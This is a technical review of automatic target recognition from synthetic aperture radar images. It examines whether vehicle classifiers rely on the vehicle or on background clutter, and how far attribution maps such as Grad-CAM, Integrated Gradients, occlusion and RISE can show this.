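# Checking that automatic target recognition relies on the vehicle and not its background

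## Vehicle recognition from radar images, and what it means to rely on the target

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software assigns a vehicle in a sensor image to one of a list of types. The sensor may be an ordinary camera, an infrared imager or a radar. Armed forces want this software because their sensors collect far more images than analysts can look through. Most current research uses neural networks, which learn the task from labelled images.

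The usual input is a chip, a small image cut out around one vehicle that an earlier step has already found. The network computes a score for each vehicle type on its list and returns the type with the highest score. The list is fixed when the network is built. For example, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021) adapted AlexNet, a network for photographs, to radar chips in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* by giving it a new last layer with one output for each vehicle class. A network built this way has no output for "none of these".

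On the radar benchmark that most researchers use, such networks return the right type for about 99% of the test chips. That figure does not show which part of the chip produced the answer. *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning* (Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason to look beyond accuracy, since a network may use features of the object or seemingly unimportant information elsewhere in the image. A classifier relies on the target if its output depends on the vehicle's pixels, so that replacing only those pixels with another vehicle's would change the answer to that vehicle's type. This reliance comes in degrees. Researchers also write that a network "attends to" the vehicle, which usually means the same thing and does not refer to attention layers, a component of some networks.

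### How a radar chip comes about

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path. The radar sends out pulses, and the delay of each echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. Position along the flight path is harder to get, because an antenna small enough for an aircraft has a wide beam and receives echoes from many objects at the same distance. SAR uses the aircraft's movement to tell these objects apart. The distance from the aircraft to each object changes from pulse to pulse in a pattern that depends on where the object is, and the phase of the echo changes with it. For each ground position, a computer corrects the phases of all the echoes and adds them up, and the sum gives the brightness of that point in the image. Together the pulses act like one very long antenna, which is why the method is called "synthetic aperture".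 *Notes on Synthetic Aperture Radar Image Quality* (Doerry and Bickel, 2024) compares the procedure to tomography and notes that it flattens a three-dimensional scene into two dimensions, as a photograph does.

The vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points. Metal plates that face the radar, and corners where two or three surfaces meet at right angles, reflect much of the energy straight back, while other surfaces deflect it elsewhere and stay dim. The pattern changes a lot as the vehicle turns, so a training set has to cover the full circle of directions in fine steps. At a resolution of 30 cm, a vehicle 6 to 10 m long spans only about 20 to 33 resolution cells, so the image shows little detail. Belloni and colleagues remark that an untrained person cannot tell one vehicle from another in these images.

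The ground around the vehicle also returns echoes, which are called clutter. Clutter has a grainy texture known as speckle. Each cell of grass or soil contains many small reflectors whose echoes reinforce or cancel one another by chance, so neighbouring cells of the same field differ in brightness.

Behind the vehicle, on the side away from the radar, lies a shadow, because the vehicle blocks the pulses and no echo returns from there. Its length follows from a right triangle. The ray that just clears the top of a vehicle of height *h* comes down at the depression angle *θ*, the angle below the horizontal at which the radar looks, and reaches flat ground at a distance *L* behind that top edge, where

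*L* = *h* / tan *θ*

For a vehicle 2.5 m high at 15°, tan *θ* is 0.268 and the shadow is about 9.3 m long, as long as many of the vehicles. The shadow shortens to 8.2 m at 17°, 4.3 m at 30° and 1.4 m at 60°. At very shallow angles, shadows can hide large parts of the scene. Doerry and Bickel reproduce an image of a golf course, made at 3°, in which the shadows of trees obscure much of one quadrant.

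### The public datasets

Three collections recur throughout the research: MSTAR from the 1990s, SAMPLE from 2019 and ATRNet-STAR from 2025. The table's entries for MSTAR and SAMPLE come from *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026). Those for ATRNet-STAR come from *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), except the chip count, which comes from *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026). The often-quoted total of 194,324 includes every image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. Azimuth is the direction from which the radar images the vehicle.

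| | MSTAR | SAMPLE | ATRNet-STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 10 military types | 10 military types | 40 civilian models |
| Chips | 3,671 for training, 3,203 for testing | 1,345 pairs, each with one simulated and one measured chip | 97,375 |
| Depression angle | 17° in training, 15° in testing | 14° to 17° | 15°, 30°, 45° and 60° |
| Azimuth | full circle, about every degree | 10° to 80° | full circle, every 5° in the city and every 30° elsewhere |
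| Ground | grass | grass in measured chips, a simulated rough surface in the others | city, factory, sandstone, woodland, bare soil |
| Resolution | 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 0.12 to 0.15 m |

The ten MSTAR vehicles are two tanks (T62 and T72), four armoured carriers and scout vehicles (BMP2, BRDM2, BTR60 and BTR70), the 2S1 howitzer, the ZSU23-4 anti-aircraft gun, a ZIL131 truck and a D7 bulldozer. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of SAR recognition studies still use this dataset. Its standard operating condition (SOC) uses images taken at a 17° depression angle for training and 15° for testing, so the test images closely match the training images. For example, the shadow of a 2.5 m tall vehicle is little more than a metre longer at 15° than at 17°. In an extended operating condition (EOC), the test images differ from the training images in some stated way, such as angle or scene. Researchers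 have devised more than 50 EOCs for MSTAR, but these are limited because most of the public images come from a single location and some vehicles are missing at the other depression angles.

SAMPLE was created because simulated radar images are cheaper than measured ones. Its makers paired each measured MSTAR chip with one simulated from a computer model of the same vehicle. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* explains how they set doors, hatches and equipment on the models to match photographs from the original collection, since at a wavelength of about 3 cm even a small hatch in the wrong position alters the echo. They did not match the ground. The simulated vehicles stand on a flat, statistically rough surface with no objects on it, and *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) notes that the speckle and brightness of this surface differ noticeably from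 those of the measured clutter. Researchers usually train on the simulated chips and test on the measured ones. Six networks that Bauer and colleagues trained this way scored between 87% and 94%. Camus and colleagues consider this test too easy because the azimuth range leaves out views from the front, back and side, and because nobody in operational use would have a model matched hatch by hatch to the vehicle in the image. *IRASNet* (2024) adds that both MSTAR and SAMPLE have only clean ground around the vehicle.

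Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR to remove these easy conditions. They flew a drone over cars, buses, trucks and special vehicles in places with walls, trees and other obstructions, recorded two frequency bands and four polarizations (combinations of the orientation of the transmitted and received waves), and shifted the vehicles away from the centre of the chips. Their standard split, SOC-40, divides the chips at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing. Their extended splits change one condition at a time between training and testing. ConvNeXt, a recent image network, scored 96.0% on SOC-40, 88.4% when the frequency band changed and 83.1% when the polarization changed. It scored 43.1% when trained at 15° and tested at steeper angles, 21.1% when trained on one sixth of the azimuth circle and tested on the rest, and 16.5% when trained on sandstone and bare soil and tested on the city,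 the factory and the woodland.

The matched split is still not a clean test, despite the greater variety. A random division can put one polarization of a view in the training set and another in the test set, which makes the two sets very alike. Also, only 11 of the 40 vehicle models appear in the woodland and bare soil scenes, so the ground in those chips is enough to rule out the other 29. These two scenes make up under a tenth of the images and can account for only a small part of any background effect, but they show how a collection schedule can make the background predictive of the label.

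### Shortcuts, and why matched test data cannot expose them

A shortcut is a cue that separates the classes in the training data but is not the property the classifier should recognise. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned the positions. The same paper describes a real case closer to radar practice, in which a classifier seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly by a metal token in the image, and used the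 rate of pneumonia at that hospital to make its predictions.

At least three rules solve the toy problem: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. No test on similarly arranged pictures can tell the three apart. This problem is general, because a rule's accuracy is the probability that it gives the right answer for an image drawn from some distribution. Suppose that one rule uses the vehicle and another uses the ground, and that both give the right answer for every chip the distribution can produce. Both score 100%, however large the test set. The distribution contains no chip on which they disagree, such as a T72 parked where the BMP2 used to stand, and only such a chip could separate them.

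MSTAR's standard test is in this position even though its training and test images differ by two degrees in angle, because that difference does not change which vehicle stands on which ground. According to Shaya, Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored high by exploiting clutter that was identical in the training and test images. Each vehicle probably stayed on its own patch of ground between passes, which would make the patch as good a label as the vehicle, but the collection details that might confirm this are not public. Networks that Shaya trained and tested with the vehicle blanked out still returned the right type for 73.3% of the chips, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

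Even a large drop in accuracy under an extended condition does not prove that a classifier relies on a shortcut. ConvNeXt drops from 96.0% on SOC-40 to 16.5% under the scene change, where the clutter is new and the vehicles also look different. Liu and colleagues show that buildings and roadside trees hide parts of the vehicles, and that nearby trees add their own echoes. A classifier that relied only on the vehicle would also lose accuracy under these conditions. Separating the two causes takes experiments that change the vehicle and its surroundings independently.

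### Where the vehicle ends in a radar image

In a radar image, some of the information about a vehicle lies outside its outline, so we can't treat everything outside the outline as background, as we could in a photograph.

A vehicle's shadow contains no echo from the vehicle, but it has the vehicle's outline, and its length *L* and the radar's depression angle *θ* give the vehicle's height, *h* = *L* tan *θ*. Dickey and Doerry's *Recovering shape from shadows in Synthetic Aperture Radar imagery* gives an algorithm that reconstructs an object's shape from its shadows in a sequence of images. A classifier that uses the shadow does not strictly rely on the target, because the shadow's pixels are not the vehicle's. Still, it seems wrong to call the shadow a shortcut, because it moves with the vehicle, unlike the surrounding grass. The shadow is a less dependable cue than the vehicle's own echoes,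 because its length changes with the angle and it is less distinct in the cluttered scenes of ATRNet-STAR than in MSTAR. In practice, a result about "the background" means little unless the reader knows whether the background included the shadow.

Height causes another displacement. SAR sorts echoes by distance, and the top of a vehicle is nearer to an elevated radar than the ground directly beneath it, so the top appears shifted towards the radar. *3-D Target Location from Stereoscopic SAR Images*, by Doerry, describes this effect, which is called layover. For a distant radar over flat ground, the shift is about *h* tan *θ*. A point 2.5 m up shifts by 0.7 m at 15° and 4.3 m at 60°, so layover grows at steeper angles, while the shadow shrinks. At steep angles, an outline drawn from the vehicle's footprint on the ground would miss part of its image.

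A pulse may also strike the ground and then the vehicle before returning, and the longer path makes the echo appear farther away than the part that produced it. Doerry and Bickel show a radar image in which a tank's single gun barrel appears three times, once from the direct echo, once from a path with one bounce off the ground and once from a path with two. These multipath echoes depend on the vehicle and the ground together, so they can't be attributed to either one alone.

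Camus and colleagues measured how much radar bounces between vehicle and ground matter for recognition. They simulated the ten MSTAR vehicles on different kinds of ground, keeping everything else the same, then trained three classifiers on each simulated set and tested them on measured MSTAR chips. Average accuracy was 77.9% without any such bounces, 79.4% with bounces from perfectly flat ground, and between 82.3% and 86.4% with nine grades of rough ground. So up to 8.5 points of accuracy depended on an interaction that belongs to neither the vehicle nor the background alone. The experiment does not show where in the chip those echoes fall, but some surely land inside the vehicle's outline. A change of ground therefore alters the vehicle's own signature, even for a classifier that ignores grass.

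In woodland, treetops can also lay over onto a vehicle, so that pixels inside its outline contain echoes from branches. Belloni and colleagues point out that cutting out the vehicle and discarding the rest of the image also removes the vehicle's shadow and multipath echoes. A classifier may therefore do worse on the cut-out even if it never used the surrounding field.

### What counts as a novel vehicle

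Reliance on the target matters most when a classifier is given a vehicle it was not trained on. The literature calls a vehicle "new" in several situations, and the correct output depends on the situation.

The vehicle may be a variant of a type already on the list, such as a T72 with different side skirts, extra fuel tanks or a turned turret. The correct label is still the original type. MSTAR allows a modest test of this, since it has three variants each of the T72 and the BMP2. Relying on the vehicle is necessary here but not enough. A network that had learned to recognise the side skirts would rely entirely on the vehicle's pixels and still fail when a crew took the skirts off.

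A vehicle may also belong to an unseen type, one with no images in the training set, in which case the right answer is "unknown". Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio call such vehicles out-of-library confusers in *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR*, and want classifiers to withstand them. A network that can only answer with one of ten known types gets every such vehicle wrong, which is why open-set recognition, where "unknown" is an allowed answer, is a separate task. A type can also be unseen at one angle only. Shaya trained networks on 40 vehicle models at 15° but on only 30 of them at 60°, then tested at 60°. The networks correctly identified 9.0% of the chips showing the ten missing models, and assigned 89.5% of them to one of the 30 models they had seen at that angle. When none of the 40 had training images at 60°, accuracy was 22.4%. The 60° view itself had apparently become a cue for the 30 models with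 training images at that angle.

In the remaining situation, somebody wants to add a new type to the list but has only a few measured images to learn from. The right answer for such a vehicle is a new name. The SAMPLE challenge problems include learning from very few measured images of each class, and learning from measured images of some classes and simulated images of the others. Liu and colleagues propose ATRNet-STAR for similar work, including class-incremental learning, in which a network learns further types one after another. The risk from the background is probably greatest here, because ten images of a new vehicle may well come from a single flight over a single site, where the ground is as constant across the images as the vehicle.

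## Attribution maps of vehicle classifiers

To find out what a trained classifier relies on, researchers often start with an attribution map, also called a saliency map or heat map, which scores each pixel of the chip by its influence on the classifier's output. Making a map requires no new data or retraining, and an analyst can lay it over the chip. If the bright part lies on the tank, the classifier seems to use the tank. The reliability of that inference depends on how the map is computed, because "influence" has several reasonable definitions that produce different maps.

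In the formulas below, *x* is the chip, *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i*, and *f*(*x*) is the network's score for one vehicle type, normally the type it returned.

### Maps from gradients

The simplest map is the plain gradient:

*g*ᵢ = ∂*f* / ∂*x*ᵢ

A gradient map gives each pixel *i* its own value, the change in the score per unit of extra brightness at that pixel. Computing the map takes one forward pass, which runs the chip through the network to get the score, and one backward pass, which applies the chain rule layer by layer back to the pixels. The fine detail is hard to use, though. *C-RISE* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes gradient maps as fast and high in resolution but usually very noisy.

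Input times gradient multiplies each value by the pixel's brightness:

*a*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ · *g*ᵢ

The result estimates how far the score would fall if the pixel went black. The estimate is exact when the score is a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses.

A classifier with only two inputs shows how the two maps differ. Let *v* be the brightness of the vehicle and *b* the brightness of the ground, and let the score for "T72" be

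*f* = 2*v* + *b*

For a chip with *v* = 3 and *b* = 4, the score is 10. The gradient assigns 2 to the vehicle and 1 to the ground, while input times gradient assigns them 6 and 4. Both maps are correct, but the gradient compares the effects of equal small changes in brightness, while input times gradient divides up this chip's score. On a brighter field, with *b* = 8, the gradient would still assign 2 and 1, but input times gradient would assign 6 and 8, and the ground would seem to dominate.

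The preparation of the chips also affects the map. Shaya, for example, trained on the logarithm of the echo strength in MSTAR. If *u* = ln *x*, then ∂*f*/∂*u* = *x* · ∂*f*/∂*x*, so the plain gradient on logarithmic chips equals input times gradient on the original ones. In the example it would be 6 to 4. Two groups could both report "the gradient" for the same vehicles and get different maps just because one of them used logarithmic chips.

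Gradients also fail where the score has levelled off. Suppose that the score depends only on the vehicle, rises by 2 per unit of brightness until *v* = 2, and then stays at 4. At *v* = 3 the gradient is zero, although the vehicle supplied the whole score. Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a reference image *x*′, often an all-black one, and averaging the gradient along the straight line from there to the chip:

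IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] d*α*

Here *α* runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the chip. In the example, the gradient is 2 for the first two thirds of this range and 0 after that, so its average is 4/3. Multiplying by the brightness of 3 gives 4, the full score. In general, the values add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over perhaps 50 steps replaces the integral, so the map takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient, and its resolution is still a single pixel.

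The choice of reference can change the map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists black, the average of the data, a training sample and a blurred image among the common choices. For the classifier *f* = 2*v* + *b*, a black reference gives the vehicle 6 and the ground 4. An average chip with *v* = 2 and *b* = 4 gives them 2 and 0. The ground gets 0 because this field is as bright as the average field, even though the score still depends on the ground in the same way.

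With a black reference, the radar shadow almost disappears from the map. Shadow pixels are nearly black, so *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ and their attribution are close to zero, however much the classifier depends on the shadow. Input times gradient has the same defect, but the plain gradient and a reference as bright as the surrounding grass avoid it. Some researchers subtract the average brightness from every chip before training, in which case zero in these formulas means medium grey rather than black.

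Each of these maps describes the score for one vehicle type, but the classifier's answer depends on which score is highest. Suppose the "T72" score is 2*v* + *b* and the "BMP2" score is *v* + *b*, where the vehicle gives *v* = 3 and the ground gives *b* = 4. The scores are then 10 and 7. The ground adds 4 to both, so it doesn't affect which is higher, yet input times gradient attributes 40% of the "T72" score to it. A map of the difference between the scores, which is *v*, would attribute nothing to the ground. Clutter can therefore appear bright in a map of one score without affecting the classifier's answer.

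### Grad-CAM and its coarse grid

ATR papers often use Grad-CAM to illustrate what a network has learned, as *A CNN-Based Method for Sparse SAR Target Classification with Grad-CAM Interpretation* does for MSTAR. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, which pass the image through layers of small filters and shrink it on the way. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern. Write *A*ᵏ for feature map number *k* and *Z* for the number of cells in it. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight, the average gradient of the score over its cells:

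*w*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*f* / ∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

*L* = ReLU( Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ᵏ )

Finally, it stretches the grid *L* to the size of the chip and interpolates between the cells. The whole method takes one forward pass and a backward pass that stops at the last convolutional layer.

Grad-CAM extends an earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), which takes the weight for each feature map from the network's final layer. CAM works only if the network averages each feature map to a single number just before that layer, so other networks must first be rebuilt and retrained. Several later methods compute the weights differently. Grad-CAM++, for example, uses higher-order gradients. Score-CAM avoids gradients by masking the chip with each feature map in turn and basing that map's weight on how far the score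 rises above that of a black image. This requires one forward pass per feature map, or 512 passes for VGG16, an older network for photographs.

Grad-CAM maps have little detail, though the smoothing in the last step makes this hard to see. For a chip of 128 by 128 pixels, VGG16's final grid has 8 by 8 cells, each 16 pixels wide. The grid in ResNet-50, another common network for photographs, and in ConvNeXt has only 4 by 4 cells, each 32 pixels wide. Vehicles are about 20 to 45 pixels long. The upper figure is the side of the median box around a vehicle in ATRNet-STAR, according to Shaya. On the 4 by 4 grid, a vehicle is between 0.6 and 1.4 cells long.

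The grid's placement is almost the worst possible for a vehicle in the middle of the chip, as in MSTAR, because four cells meet at that point. Even if a network relies only on the vehicle, all four cells light up and form a block of 64 by 64 pixels. A vehicle box of 45 by 45 pixels fills just under half of this block, and a box of 20 by 20 fills about a tenth. The rest of the block covers shadow and grass that had no influence on the score. Smoothing spreads the bright area further, until it fades out 48 pixels from the centre.

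The cells also don't reliably show where the information came from. Each cell of VGG16's last convolutional layer draws on a window 196 pixels wide, wider than the whole chip, so a bright cell over grass may hold information about the vehicle beside it.

Enlarging the chip to 224 by 224 pixels helps a little, because the ResNet-50 grid then has 7 by 7 cells, each about 18 pixels across in the original chip. Earlier layers have finer grids, but they respond to simple patterns that many vehicle types share, such as edges and bright points.

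The ReLU step causes a different problem by removing evidence against a type from that type's map. If a patch of ground lowers the BMP2 score and so helps "T72" to win, the T72 map may not show it.

### Maps from hiding parts of the chip

Other methods need no gradients, only the ability to run the network on altered chips. Sliding-window occlusion covers a small square *p*, records how far the score falls, moves the square and repeats:

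*D*(*p*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *p* covered)

Covering a 128-pixel chip with a 16-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time takes 225 forward passes, plus one for the original. The finest detail the map shows is about the size of the square. Moving the square one pixel at a time takes 12,769 passes and makes the map smoother, but doesn't make the detail finer. Belloni and colleagues made occlusion maps for whole groups of radar chips.

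Occlusion maps made with small squares favour compact cues over spread-out ones, and the cues in MSTAR's clutter seem to be spread out. When Shaya widened the blanked square in the background-only chips from 64 to 96 pixels, accuracy fell only from 74.9% to 73.3%. A 16-pixel occluding square hides 13% of a 45-pixel vehicle box but only 1.6% of the chip, so it removes little of the information a network can get from the ground. The map may therefore be bright on the vehicle and dark on the grass even if the network relies heavily on the grass.

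The square's fill also matters. It is usually black, but a black patch beside a vehicle looks much like a radar shadow, and a black patch over the shadow itself barely changes the image.

RISE, short for randomized input sampling for explanation, hides many places at once. It draws a coarse grid of random zeros and ones, stretches it into a smooth mask *M* as large as the chip, multiplies the chip by the mask and records the score. After *N* masks, the importance of pixel *i* is

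*S*ᵢ ≈ [1 / (*N* · E[*M*])] · Σₙ *f*(*x* ⊙ *M*ₙ) · *M*ₙ(*i*)

where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication and E[*M*] is the average value of the masks. In words, *S*ᵢ is the average score over the masks that left pixel *i* visible. For *f* = 2*v* + *b* and masks that show each region half the time, the vehicle gets 6 + 2 = 8 and the ground gets 4 + 3 = 7. Each region picks up half of the other's contribution, so the map looks much flatter than an occlusion map of the same classifier, which gives 6 and 4.

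LIME cuts the image into patches, hides random sets of them and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores. The weight of each patch is its attribution. SHAP estimates the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. Start from an image with every region hidden, reveal the regions one at a time, and credit each with the change in score when it appears. The Shapley value of region *r* is its average credit over all possible orders:

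*φ*ᵣ = average over orders of [*F*(*S* ∪ {*r*}) − *F*(*S*)]

where *S* is the set of regions already visible and *F*(*S*) is the score with only those regions showing. Three regions (vehicle, shadow and clutter) need eight different images. Each further region doubles the number, so for single pixels SHAP can only sample.

Averaging over orders matters when either the vehicle or the ground alone is enough for the right answer. Suppose the score is 1 if at least one of them is visible and 0 if neither is. Hiding only one leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives both an attribution of 0. The Shapley value gives each 1/2, because whichever is revealed first raises the score from 0 to 1, and each comes first in half of the orders. MSTAR may well contain this kind of redundancy, since networks do well on it from the ground alone.

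The table gives the cost of each method for one chip of 128 by 128 pixels, with typical settings.

| Method | Network passes | Finest detail |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 pixel, noisy |
| Input times gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 pixel, noisy |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 1 pixel |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 short backward | one grid cell, 16 to 32 pixels |
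| Occlusion, 16-pixel square, steps of 8 | 226 forward | about 16 pixels |
| RISE, 4,000 masks from a 7 by 7 grid | 4,000 forward | about 18 pixels |
| Shapley value of three regions | 8 forward | one region |

For a single chip none of this is expensive. RISE maps for all 3,203 test chips of MSTAR would take nearly 13 million passes.

Some groups apply several attribution methods to their networks, as Melzer, Severa and Vineyard did for radar classifiers in *Exploring SAR ATR with Neural Networks*. The resulting maps may disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They think it usually makes no sense to ask which of two such maps is correct, because each method defines importance differently.

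They also distinguish attribution from a causal effect, which is the change in the output when the input is changed. Reliance on the target, as defined earlier, is the causal effect of replacing the vehicle's pixels with another vehicle's. None of these maps is made by replacing the vehicle that way. Even occlusion replaces it with a black or blurred patch, which has no correct class.

### What maps showed on MSTAR

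The most important map result for radar ATR comes from *On the Importance of Visual Explanation and Segmentation for SAR ATR Using Deep Learning*, which Matijs Heiligers and Albert Huizing presented at the 2018 IEEE Radar Conference in Oklahoma City. They applied Grad-CAM to a convolutional network that scored 97.6% on MSTAR. Shaya reports that they found the network relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. Heiligers and Huizing also used segmentation masks, which mark the pixels of the vehicle and the shadow, to restrict the input to one region. They reported 97.2% for target-only input and 77.0% for shadow-only input.

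The loss of 0.4 points amounts to about a dozen chips in a test set of 3,000, so the vehicles' own echoes were evidently enough to tell the ten types apart. If the maps are right, the network still used the ground for most types. A network can learn a shortcut even when the vehicle alone would be enough, so a high target-only score is not evidence that a network trained on whole chips relies on the target.

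A coarse grid spreads part of every attribution map onto the grass around the vehicle. This would happen for all ten types, because every MSTAR vehicle sits in the middle of its chip. Blur alone therefore doesn't explain why six types came out differently from the other four, although differences in vehicle size might explain some of it. The maps are also less reliable at the boundary between clutter and shadow. It matters a lot whether the network used the vehicle, its shadow or the grass, but a cell 16 or 32 pixels wide next to the vehicle can contain all three.

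A shadow takes its shape from the vehicle, so a map that is bright on the shadow would be much less worrying than one that is bright on the grass. The 77.0% result on shadow-only input supports this, but it may be partly due to the masks. A mask that follows an outline can reveal that outline to the network even if the pixels inside are blank. This may also have raised the 97.2% result on target-only input. Shaya avoided this problem by using a square of the same size for every chip.

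The "six of ten" count also does not measure how much the clutter contributed. Even when a type's map lies on the vehicle, the classifier may have identified that type correctly because clutter lowered the scores of the other nine. Grad-CAM would not show this, because it discards negative values. Conversely, clutter that raises every type's score can appear in a map without affecting the answer.

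The result is credible mainly because networks trained without the vehicle still classified most MSTAR chips correctly, which shows that the clutter did contain the information the maps indicated. The maps suggest that a network trained on whole chips also used this information, even though the vehicle was visible.

Four years later, *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) reached the opposite conclusion on the same dataset. It concludes from Grad-CAM heat maps, supported by LIME and SHAP, that the network uses only target information and that clutter "plays no role". The paper aims to refute the idea that networks classify MSTAR vehicles solely by clutter, which is a stronger claim than Heiligers and Huizing's finding.

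The two papers don't necessarily contradict each other, since two networks with similar accuracy can learn different cues. But "no role" seems too strong a conclusion to draw from heat maps. A 128-pixel chip has seven times as many pixels outside a 45-pixel vehicle box as inside it. If each pixel outside had one fifth of the influence of a pixel inside, the map would look dark everywhere except on the vehicle, but the surroundings would have about 40% more total influence than the vehicle. Settling the question would require adding up the attribution in each region. The same applies to the LIME and SHAP maps, since both methods divide the credit for a spread-out cue among many patches, making each patch look unimportant.

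In *Investigating the saliency of SAR image chips*, Lewis, Scarnati and Parke (2020) compared several map methods on networks they had trained on simulated radar chips. They assumed that well-trained networks focus on the labelled object and ignore the background, so they took a map that highlighted the vehicle as the sign of a good network. But the network of Heiligers and Huizing was also well trained by the usual measure, accuracy on matched test data, and its maps highlighted clutter.

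Classifiers are also least likely to rely on the background when they are trained on simulated chips. If the simulator generates the ground in the same random way for every vehicle, the ground contains nothing that identifies the type, and a network gains little by using it. An attribution map that highlights the vehicle would then be weak evidence that the same kind of network relies on the vehicle when trained on measured chips, where each vehicle may have been imaged on its own patch of field.

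### Maps designed for radar

Several groups have concluded that standard attribution methods work badly on radar images and have built their own. Zhu and colleagues blame low resolution and speckle, and point out that stretching a small feature map to the size of the chip can shift the bright area. They describe CAM maps of radar chips as diffuse and inaccurately positioned.

Self-Matching CAM, from 2021, replaces the single weight of each feature map with a separate weight for every pixel. It computes these weights by multiplying the feature map by the radar chip, pixel by pixel. Its maps trace the edge of the vehicle, whereas Grad-CAM produces a blob.

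The sharp edge comes from the chip, though, not the network. A vehicle contains most of the brightest pixels in an MSTAR chip, so multiplying the chip by completely flat feature maps, which hold no information about location, would still give a picture of the vehicle.

The Self-Matching CAM paper compares the method with five other CAM methods on an AlexNet trained on MSTAR. One test hid the region that each map highlighted and measured how much the network's confidence fell, and a second test kept only that region. With Self-Matching CAM, confidence fell a lot in the first test and little in the second, from which the paper concludes that the method locates the target precisely. Both tests are better than checking whether the map overlaps the vehicle, because they measure the network's response. They can show that the highlighted region matters to the network, but not that this region is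 the target, which has to be assumed.

A later experiment in the same work makes the claim harder to accept. The developers masked all the chips, keeping only the highlighted regions, and the original AlexNet could not classify them. They suspected that it had learned coincidental cues unrelated to the target. They may be right, but a map that precisely located the network's evidence should have preserved those cues. The failure is also hard to reconcile with the small loss of confidence in the earlier test.

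*SC-SM CAM* (Feng, Ji and colleagues, 2021) extends Self-Matching CAM by using spectral clustering to group similar feature maps. The paper tests the method with an insertion check, which restores the most important pixels first. With 5% of the pixels restored, SC-SM CAM scored 0.593 and Self-Matching CAM scored 0.033. SC-SM CAM's score was higher at 20%, at 0.815, but only 0.267 at 60%, so the check apparently also measures how the network responds to partly empty chips.

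C-RISE, the method of Zhu and colleagues, changes RISE in two ways. It fills hidden areas with a blurred version of the chip instead of black, and it clusters the masks by the features they capture so that it can weight similar masks together. The blur is a clear improvement because it avoids false shadows and hard edges. The case for clustering is weaker. Zhu and colleagues argue that it concentrates more of the map's energy on the target area and that this makes the model more interpretable.

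Scoring attribution maps by how well they highlight the vehicle assumes that the classifier relies on the vehicle. If a network instead recognises vehicles by the grass around them, a faithful map highlights the grass and scores poorly, while a method that highlights the vehicle regardless scores well. Choosing methods by this criterion therefore favours those that show reliance on the vehicle whether or not the classifier relies on it. Such maps may still help an analyst find the vehicle in a noisy chip, but they are of little use for checking what the classifier relies on.

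The same problem could also affect training. *LIME-Assisted Automatic Target Recognition with SAR Images* (2023) uses an interpretability metric to choose which chips of old vehicle types to keep when a network learns new types. If such a metric gave higher scores to maps that highlight the vehicle, errors in the maps would affect which chips are kept.

Cui, Yang and colleagues raise a different objection in *Explainability of Deep Networks for SAR Target Recognition via Class Activation Mapping*. They argue that a CAM map is a static picture of the regions that influenced one decision and cannot show how those regions vary. This objection is more useful for the question of reliance. Maps that still highlighted the vehicle after it moved from one field to another would be better evidence that the classifier relies on it than any number of maps from a single field.

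### Transformers and foundation models

The map studies described so far date mostly from 2018 to 2023 and mostly examined convolutional networks. Some newer classifiers are transformers, which cut the chip into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. One example is SARATR-X, a foundation model, which means it was trained on a large general collection (about 180,000 radar images) and users then adapt it to their own task.

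Gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE work on a transformer without changes. Grad-CAM needs a grid, but the tokens can serve as one. The main layers of SARATR-X hold 14 by 14 tokens for an input of 224 by 224 pixels. Shaya enlarged 128-pixel chips to this size, so each token covers about 9 by 9 pixels of the original chip and a vehicle is two to five tokens long. This is much finer than ConvNeXt's 4 by 4 grid. But tokens exchange information in every layer, so by the last layer a token at the edge of the chip may contain information about the vehicle in the middle.

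Transformers also produce attention maps, which are easy to mistake for attribution maps. Their attention layers compute weights that set how much of each token's content passes to every other token, and researchers can display these weights as an image. A large weight means only that content was passed on. The final score may hardly depend on that content, so a network can "attend" to the vehicle in this sense without relying on it.

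A transformer takes the image as a set of patches, so a researcher can occlude part of the image by leaving patches out instead of painting over them. This removes the need to choose between black and blur, although a classifier trained only on complete chips might still perform badly when patches are missing.

Reliable maps of these models would help to show how much each relies on the ground when trained on whole MSTAR chips, which accuracy does not measure. SARATR-X and ConvNeXt score the same on whole chips, but SARATR-X scored higher when Shaya trained both on the ground alone. SARATR-X can therefore learn more from the ground, but this result does not show how much it uses the ground when the vehicle is also in the training images.

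## Testing whether an attribution map can be trusted

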